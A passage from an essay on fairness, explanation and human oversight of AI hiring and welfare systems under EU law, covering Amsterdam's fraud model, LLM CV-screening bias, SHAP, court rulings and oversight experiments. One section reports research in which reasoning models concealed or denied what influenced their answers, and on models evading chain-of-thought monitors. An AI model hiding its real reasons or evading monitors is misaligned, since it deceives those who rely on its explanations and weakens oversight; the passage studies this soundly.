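Timing is another problem for the argument. Courts judge a practice after someone complains, but Article 10 will require the vendor to examine and correct bias before sale. Without a measure, the vendor cannot tell whether a correction has worked. *Co-designing for Compliance* sensibly argues that fairness tests are valuable for spotting risks, even though a court may find discrimination in a system that passes one or accept a disparity that fails one. Wachter and colleagues seem right that software cannot certify a system as lawful, but that is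 no reason for a vendor to put off measuring bias.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam openly chose a fairness measure and tried hard to satisfy it. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Dutch officials had reason to be careful after the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published a detailed analysis of the model in 2025 under the title *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

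The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, none of which stated gender or ethnic background, and sent every application scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. It was an explainable boosting machine, which lets people see how each feature affects the score. The city trained it on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers using the old process flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

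People whom the model flagged could have to hand over bank statements or receive a home visit. The city therefore chose to equalise the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated this measure and three others for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
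| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating (FPR) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged (1 − PPV) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse than Dutch applicants on the first three measures but better on the fourth. A less scrupulous city could have reported only the fourth and claimed that its model did not disadvantage foreigners.

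Amsterdam instead reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to people with a Western nationality among the cases worth investigating, and to people with a non-Western nationality among the cases not worth investigating. The first model had wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as others, and after reweighting the difference nearly vanished. But the gap in the fourth measure grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

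The City of Amsterdam stated in its public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than caseworkers at recognising applications worth investigating. The city used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22 per cent more likely to flag women wrongly than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It was also meant to reduce the number of investigations and raise the share that found a problem, but investigations increased and that share hardly changed. The city shelved the project in late November 2023.

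Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations. The city could have fixed the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Data protection law kept the individual records private, so the newsroom had to rely on the city to run the newsroom's tests. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Amsterdam had done much of what Article 10 will require. It examined its data, found a bias and corrected it by reweighting, but the correction did not hold for new applicants. The city discovered this in a pilot on live applications and was willing to act on the result. An authority that had stopped before the pilot would have had good documentation for a model that was unfair in use.

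### Language models that screen applicants

Amsterdam's model had 15 inputs, but a large language model can read a whole CV, including the applicant's name. In June 2026 a US federal judge ruled that Workday, which supplies screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models by asking them whether to invite fictitious applicants to a telephone screening for real American jobs. The applicants came in pairs that were identical except for their names. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose people with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than people with typically Black names. The later models either favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points or showed no significant gap.

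Results for gender followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' alignment training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutrality, which is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023. Gaps of this size matter when few applicants succeed. If 13 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another succeed, the second group's rate is 77 per cent of the first's, below the 80 per cent required by the four-fifths rule.

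Results can vary with the task. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to estimate salaries from male and female versions of 2,484 CVs. Both versions of each CV had the same work history, education and skills, but they differed in name, pronouns and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 0.98 and 2.82 per cent. In a smaller test with identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Much of the gap therefore came from the descriptive words. Favouring words such as "decisive" could be indirect discrimination if women's CVs tend to use the other words, even if an employer considers it a neutral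 preference for decisive people.

In a 2025 study that Keita and colleagues review, a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. A test of gender alone would miss the disadvantage to Black men, so the law's difficulty with intersectional discrimination matters in practice.

The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that assertive language in advertisements lowered six models' scores for women, and coded exclusionary language lowered them for non-white candidates. The effect came mainly from an explicit label stating the candidate's group, which real CVs rarely contain, so it may be weaker in practice. By contrast, *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that a language model gave gender and ethnicity minimal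 weight when matching freelancers with projects.

These experiments raise the legal problem of direct discrimination, which Wachter and colleagues thought would be rare in automated systems. If a model lowers a score because a name sounds Black or female, the discrimination looks more direct than indirect, and the employer could not defend it as a proportionate way of finding good staff.

Telling the model to be fair does not reliably prevent discrimination. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that anti-bias instructions which worked in simple tests failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name, its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. Editing the models'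 internal representations of race and gender kept the differences below 2.5 per cent. A test on bare CVs is therefore weak evidence of how the vendor's ranking system will behave with a real employer's instructions. The vendor also needs to test again whenever it replaces the underlying model, because the new one may favour a different group.

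## Interpretability and the right to an explanation

The woman whom the ranking system placed 140th cannot judge whether it treated her fairly unless she knows how it arrived at her score. Transparency means openness about the system as a whole, including the fact that the employer uses it, its purpose, its data and its known weaknesses. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how the system turns an input into an output. An explanation is an account of one output or decision, given to a particular person for a particular purpose. Traceability means that someone can later reconstruct which system version, data and settings produced an output.

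A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A vendor could publish every parameter of a large neural network, and still no reader would be able to follow how it scores a CV. Complete logs would make the woman's ranking traceable, but they might show only that the system received her CV at 10:14 and returned a score of 61.

People also need different things from an explanation. The vendor's engineers need enough detail to find faults, such as a heavy penalty for career breaks. The recruiter needs to know what a score of 61 means and when to distrust it. The applicant needs the reasons for her own result, in words she can follow, so that she can correct an error or contest the decision. A regulator needs evidence about many applicants and, because a persuasive explanation can be wrong, some way to check that the vendor's account is true.

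### What deployers must be able to interpret

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as recruiters, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that can create risks. Where applicable, they must also describe features that help explain an output and give the information deployers need to interpret it.

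The article allows a vendor to sell a neural network whose workings people cannot read, as long as the recruiter can interpret its results, but the Act does not specify how well she must understand them. She might need to know only that scores run from 0 to 100 and predict managers' ratings, or she might need to see what in a CV produced a score of 61. The stronger requirement fits the article's purpose better, since a recruiter who sees only a number cannot notice that the system has misread a foreign diploma. Under either reading, the applicant never receives the instructions.

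### SCHUFA and what counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This protection does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, to give people a copy of their data on request and, for decisions of this kind, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

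Much depends on the word "solely". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) usually known as *SCHUFA*, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weightings secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

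The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it (quoted by the law firm Michalsons). Otherwise nobody would have owed the woman an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the number. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' description of this as a "lacuna in legal protection". The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that this prohibition applies even if the person never invokes it. The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption for credit scoring applied.

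The Court did not define "strongly". In the hiring example, the recruiter reads only the first 30 of 300 applications, so no human considered the woman in 140th place, and the ranking alone led to her rejection. Article 22 very probably covers that rejection. The applicant in 12th place, whose CV the recruiter read carefully before rejecting it, has a much weaker claim. The employer would normally have to answer such claims, because a software vendor usually handles applicants' data on the employer's behalf, whereas SCHUFA scored people on its own account.

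The employer would then need one of the three exceptions. Consent is doubtful when someone who refuses it may not get the job, and the employer would struggle to show that hiring required leaving 270 applications unread.

### Dun & Bradstreet and trade secrets

The GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision" only in a recital, not in its articles, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that no right to explanation existed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled the question by finding "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15.

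A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and gave her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was insufficient, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had done enough. A second court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to give her a list of scores it had produced with the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

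The Court instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not use either. The complexity of a system does not excuse a failure to explain it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

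This standard follows from the purpose the Court gave the right, which is to let people contest a decision. However, CK would get an account she can understand but might not be able to verify, and in her case the account seems to have differed from the real assessment. The judges partly addressed this by requiring the firm to explain any such difference.

They also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to refuse an explanation. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national legislature cannot make that decision in advance, so the Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access where a trade secret was at risk. The protection is considerable in law, but CK was still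 in court more than five years after the first ruling in her favour. The Court of Justice does not appear to have revised either judgment since.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 will help people whom the GDPR leaves out, such as the applicant in 12th place. She can ask the employer for clear and meaningful explanations of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. She can do this even if a human made the decision, provided that the employer based it on the system's output.

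| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, including scores on which someone else draws strongly | Those based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
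| Who must explain | The controller | The deployer |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so the woman in 140th place would rely mainly on the GDPR. Article 86's wording is also less demanding in one respect. An employer might say that the system ranked the applicants, the recruiter read the first thirty and relevant experience mattered most, which describes the system's role without showing how it scored anyone. The Court might well read "meaningful" as it did in *Dun & Bradstreet*, but it has not yet had a case on Article 86.

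The 2026 amendment postponed part of the Act but not Article 86, which on its wording may have applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so job applicants probably cannot use it before then. Even after that date, an employer whose older system is exempt under Article 111 probably owes no explanation under Article 86.

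### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Article 22 has not changed, but a second "Digital Omnibus", which the Commission proposed in November 2025, may change it. This proposal is separate from the one that amended the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection bodies asked for clarification, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

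The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, have been more cautious. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, keeps the structure of a prohibition. The change is in a recital on the contract exception. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, words it to say that the fact that a human could also take the decision "does not prevent the controller" from automating it. This would remove the main obstacle for the employer, which could no longer lose simply because a recruiter was able to read the other 270 applications. The employer would still have to show that the decision was necessary for entering into a contract.

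The same draft affects access requests under Article 15. The Commission had wanted to treat requests made for purposes other than data protection as abuse. The Council's draft requires the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention, but its examples include an intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". An employer might use this against an applicant who wants evidence for a discrimination claim. netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) mentions Uber drivers who used access requests to defend their employment rights.

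The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February, and the two can negotiate only after that. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a joint draft report by two parliamentary committees, published in June, largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier committee text.

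### Models simple enough to read

The law requires an explanation but does not specify a method. The most direct method is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. A short list of rules, a small decision tree or a table of points lets a reader work out the result by hand. If the ranking system gave four points for each year of experience and ten for a licence, the applicant could check her own total.

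Models become harder to read as they grow. A person can easily follow a decision tree with five branches but not one with five thousand, although both use the same kind of rule. A readable model may also use inputs that are hard to understand, such as a "communication score" that another system produced from a video.

### Feature attribution and the Shapley formula

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. One widely used method comes from Lloyd Shapley, an economist who in 1953 asked how players who cooperate should share what they earn. Lundberg and Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The contribution of feature *i* is

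φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of features and *v*(*S*) is the score when the system has only the features in the set *S*. The sum covers every set that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the weight of each such set, and the second is the number of points that adding *i* to the set adds to the score. The formula gives the average contribution of *i* over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

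Suppose the system gives an applicant 50 points with neither feature, 60 with experience only, 54 with a degree only and 70 with both. The two features can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half.

| Order | Points for experience | Points for the degree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experience first | 60 − 50 = 10 | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| Degree first | 70 − 54 = 16 | 54 − 50 = 4 |
| Average | 13 | 7 |

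The contributions add up to 20, the difference between 50 and 70. This is one of the method's attractions, because no points remain unexplained.

Suppose the shortlist required 75 points, and the employer tells the rejected applicant that experience gave her 13 points and her degree 7. Both figures are positive, so they do not explain why she was rejected or what would have helped. The 7 points do not show what her degree is worth either, because a degree adds 10 points for someone with experience and 4 for someone without. She also cannot tell from these figures whether rewarding a degree is reasonable for this job.

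The figures also depend on the reference applicant used for comparison. A model usually cannot run with an input missing, so the software substitutes the reference applicant's value. If the reference applicant has a degree, the starting score is 54, and the same calculation gives experience 16 points and the degree none. Both sets of figures are correct, and a vendor can choose the one that looks better.

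The calculation takes longer with more features. Amsterdam's welfare model had 15 inputs, which make 32,768 possible sets, and 50 inputs would make about a quadrillion, so software often has to estimate. These estimates can mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the artificial cases that the explanation software generated, so the software often pointed to harmless features. A rejected applicant most wants to know how changing an input would change the model's output, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that methods of this family can do no better than random guessing at showing this.

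### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. For example, if an applicant with experience but no degree scores 60 and the cut-off is 65, the employer can tell her that with a degree she would have scored 70 and been shortlisted. This is close to what the Court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell set out the method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The software looks for altered data *x*′ that minimise

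λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *x* is the applicant's real data, *f* is the model and *y*′ is the score she needed. The first term is large if the altered data miss that score. The second, *d*, measures how much the data have changed, and λ sets the balance between the two. Nobody has to understand the inside of the model, and an inspector with access to it can check the answer by running it on the altered data.

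There are usually several changes that could each have led to a rejected job applicant being accepted. A degree might have been enough, but so might two more years of experience or a different postcode, and an employer would rather mention the degree than the postcode. Some changes are impossible for the applicant to make, such as becoming five years younger, but an explanation like that would be valuable evidence of age discrimination. When a recruiter reads only the top thirty applications in a ranking, there is also no fixed cut-off, so an applicant who earns a degree may still be rejected the next year if the other applicants all have one too.

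A counterfactual seems the most useful of the three methods for contesting a decision, especially if the employer has to give several and include any that involve protected grounds. It doesn't show how the system treats everyone else, so a regulator looking for bias would still need the group statistics.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that explaining an opaque model is the wrong aim for high-stakes decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

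1. People who make or challenge high-stakes decisions need to know how the model really works.
2. A separate explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original.
3. An unfaithful explanation can hide errors and create misplaced trust.
4. An interpretable model of similar accuracy usually exists, at least where the data consist of meaningful features such as age or number of previous convictions.
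5. Organisations should therefore not use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well.

The first premise is convincing for regulators and engineers, but an applicant may care less about the mechanism than about whether her own result was right.

Rudin supports the second and third with a simple example. If an explanatory model agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing. This is a serious objection to approximations but a weaker one to counterfactuals, which can be incomplete and still true. For example, "With a degree you would have scored 70" is accurate even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model.

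Most of the dispute concerns the fourth premise. Rudin's group produced a list of three rules, using only age, sex and number of previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, the proprietary tool in the fairness dispute described earlier. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a readable model that predicted deaths among some 14,000 pneumonia patients with an AUC of 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. Doctors could also see that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk of dying. It had learned this because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment had saved them. A black box would probably have learned the same dangerous rule without anyone noticing.

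The evidence is weaker for images, sound and free text, where neural networks perform far better than any model that people can read. One example is a system that ranks job applicants using their whole CVs. Its vendor could use a language model to extract facts such as years of experience and licences, then rank applicants with a readable table of points. The extraction would remain opaque, but applicants could at least correct wrong facts. Rudin also concedes that good interpretable models can take more skill and effort to build, and notes that companies earn money from secret models.

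Rudin's conclusion is deliberately limited to cases where an interpretable model performs equally well. For structured data, such cases seem common enough that a vendor should have to show why its product is an exception. Rudin suggests a milder version of this requirement, under which anyone who sells a black box must also report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. The AI Act contains no such rule. Interpretability does not guarantee fairness, however. Amsterdam chose a model whose workings people could inspect, and it was still biased.

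### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Experiments on whether interpretability helps people have mostly had disappointing results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked about 3,800 participants to predict the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw a clear model, with its factors and weights shown, and others saw only the model's predictions. Those who saw a clear model with two factors were better at anticipating its predictions, but they did not follow good predictions more closely. People who saw a clear model were also worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra detail distracted participants.

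In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) used tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, such as judging the tone of reviews. People did better with the AI's recommendations, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Participants in online experiments have little at stake, but a study of professionals found a similar problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73 per cent.

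| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Standard AI model | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI model | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of an X-ray behind the AI's prediction. When the model was biased, the images sometimes highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have warned the clinicians. The improvement of about two points was too small to distinguish from chance.

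Explanations can work when they make an AI's answers easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot. This suggests a practical standard for Article 13, that explanations should help users check the system's output. A recruiter can verify "the system found no driving licence in this CV" in a few seconds, but has no way to check a note that "experience contributed 13 points".

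### Do language models report their real reasons?

A ranking system built on a language model can write a fluent explanation of its scores at almost no cost. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer. An employer could easily send either text to a rejected applicant, but the model produces it in the same way as any other text, and it may not match the process that produced the score.

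In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, Walden (2026) extended the test by asking models directly about the unusual content of the prompt. Models still denied relying on hints that had changed their answers.

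The gap also appears in hiring. In the experiments by Karvonen and Marks, interview rates differed by race and gender, but the models' written reasoning showed no sign of either. It contained neutral remarks about qualifications, so a recruiter who read it would have found nothing wrong.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) is more encouraging. It distinguishes reasoning that merely accompanies an answer from reasoning the model needs to reach it. When a task is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, those steps tend to appear in the text, and models could hide them only with considerable help. But a model can score a CV without intermediate steps, so a candidate's name can influence the score without the model mentioning it.

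This matters legally because *Dun & Bradstreet* requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and a plausible account of the candidate's qualifications does not meet that standard if the name changed the result. An employer would have better evidence if it changed one detail of the CV, such as the name or a career break, and ran the system again. It would have to run each version many times, because a language model can give the same CV different scores on different runs.

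## Human oversight

An explanation of an AI system helps only if somebody can act on it. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override or stop the system while it is in use.

People can oversee a decision before, during or after it. Beforehand, an employer might test the ranking system on last year's applications and decide which vacancies to use it for. During the decision, the recruiter reviews the ranking and chooses the shortlist. Afterwards, someone might reconsider a rejection if the applicant complains, or check a year's rejections for patterns. Timing affects which faults people can find. A recruiter with one application in front of her may notice that the system has misread a diploma, but she cannot see that it ranks women slightly lower on average. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore separate real-time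 oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study combined results and redesign or retrain the system. They add compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts.

The 2019 Ethics Guidelines use three other terms. A human *in the loop* can intervene in every decision, as when a recruiter confirms each rejection. A human *on the loop* monitors the system and steps in if something looks wrong, as when a manager watches the totals while the software sends the rejections. A human *in command* decides whether, when and how to use the system at all. These terms describe a person's position, not how well she does the job. A recruiter who clicks "confirm" 270 times in ten minutes is still in the loop, but after the *SCHUFA* ruling the rejections may count as automated decisions despite her clicks.

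### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which the 2026 amendment left unchanged, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

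- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state.

The vendor of a system that ranks job applications would have to let the recruiter open applications below the top thirty and move one up. The duty to make people aware of automation bias is weaker than the others, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it.

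A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a railway station with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts one false match in five. If they judge independently, both will accept only one in 25. If the second reviewer defers to the first one's verdict, the rate stays at one in five, so most of the protection comes from keeping the reviews separate. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This wide exception matters because a false match in these areas can lead to someone losing their liberty.

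The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, such as an employer, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who has to justify herself to her manager every time she overrides the system's ranking of candidates, but never when she accepts it, has little authority in practice.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The softened version requires only measures to support AI literacy, which must take account of the staff's knowledge and the people on whom they use the system. The European Union explained in recital 8 that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden, especially for smaller firms. Once the high-risk rules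 apply, Article 26 will still require overseers to be competent.

### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

Oversight protects people only if the overseer can detect errors, has time to look for them and has the authority to correct them. The overseer must also not introduce more errors than they correct.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones and wrongly overturns 3 per cent of the right ones.

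| | Without review | With review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations that stand | 50 | 30 |
| Right recommendations wrongly overturned | 0 | 28.5 |
| Total errors | 50 | 58.5 |

The reviewer catches 20 mistakes and adds an average of 28.5. In general, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that she corrects and *o* the share of right ones that she overturns, review reduces errors only when

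*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *o*

With these values of *c* and *o*, the reviewer reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than about 7 per cent of the time. If it were wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, she would reduce the errors to 87. The same reviewer can therefore improve a mediocre system and make a good one worse. To avoid adding errors in the original example, she would have to correct at least 57 per cent of the wrong recommendations, or overturn no more than 2.1 per cent of the right ones.

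The count weights all errors equally, but errors often differ in severity. If the 20 mistakes she catches would each have left a patient untreated, and the 28.5 she adds lead only to unnecessary blood tests, the review is well worth having.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. If a recruiter reads only the top thirty of 300 applications ranked by an AI system, she can remove an unsuitable person from the shortlist but cannot add a suitable woman ranked 140th. The employer could partly solve this by mixing in twenty randomly chosen applications from the other 270 and hiding all the ranks.

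The problem is worse with AI agents, which take actions as well as recommending them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs, and need to supervise it while it works. For example, a recruitment agent may already have sent the rejections by the time a recruiter sees the interview schedule.

### Experiments with recruiters, lenders and judges

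*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021; journal version 2022) is the best-known case against relying on human oversight. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a public body can adopt a flawed algorithm and escape scrutiny by pointing to the official who reviews it. At the time, most of his evidence concerned simple risk scores.

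The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, later ran an experiment on uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

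One group decided without AI advice. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The third group was as likely to follow the AI's advice as the second, even though the researchers had told its members that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair system they no longer did, and with the generic system they discriminated against women. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore diagnose algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is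 good, rather than automation bias. A discriminatory system can still do harm when people do not follow it closely, since modest influence over many decisions was enough here to reverse the direction of the gender bias.

Adding numbers is a poor substitute for a real job, and only a few euros were at stake. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A recruiter who thinks her employer is happy with a biased ranking is unlikely to correct it.

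Records of real decisions also suggest that overrides often lead to worse outcomes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions made worse hires on average. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events. An average across all judges would not have shown this difference, so an organisation may gain more from identifying who overrides well than from encouraging or discouraging overrides in general.

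### Experiments with doctors

Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead even doctors, who are highly trained and used to checking evidence. In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

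Training does not remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations, and this group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other after adjustment. Few employers will give a recruiter 20 hours of training under the softened Article 4, and this trial suggests that even that much would leave her vulnerable.

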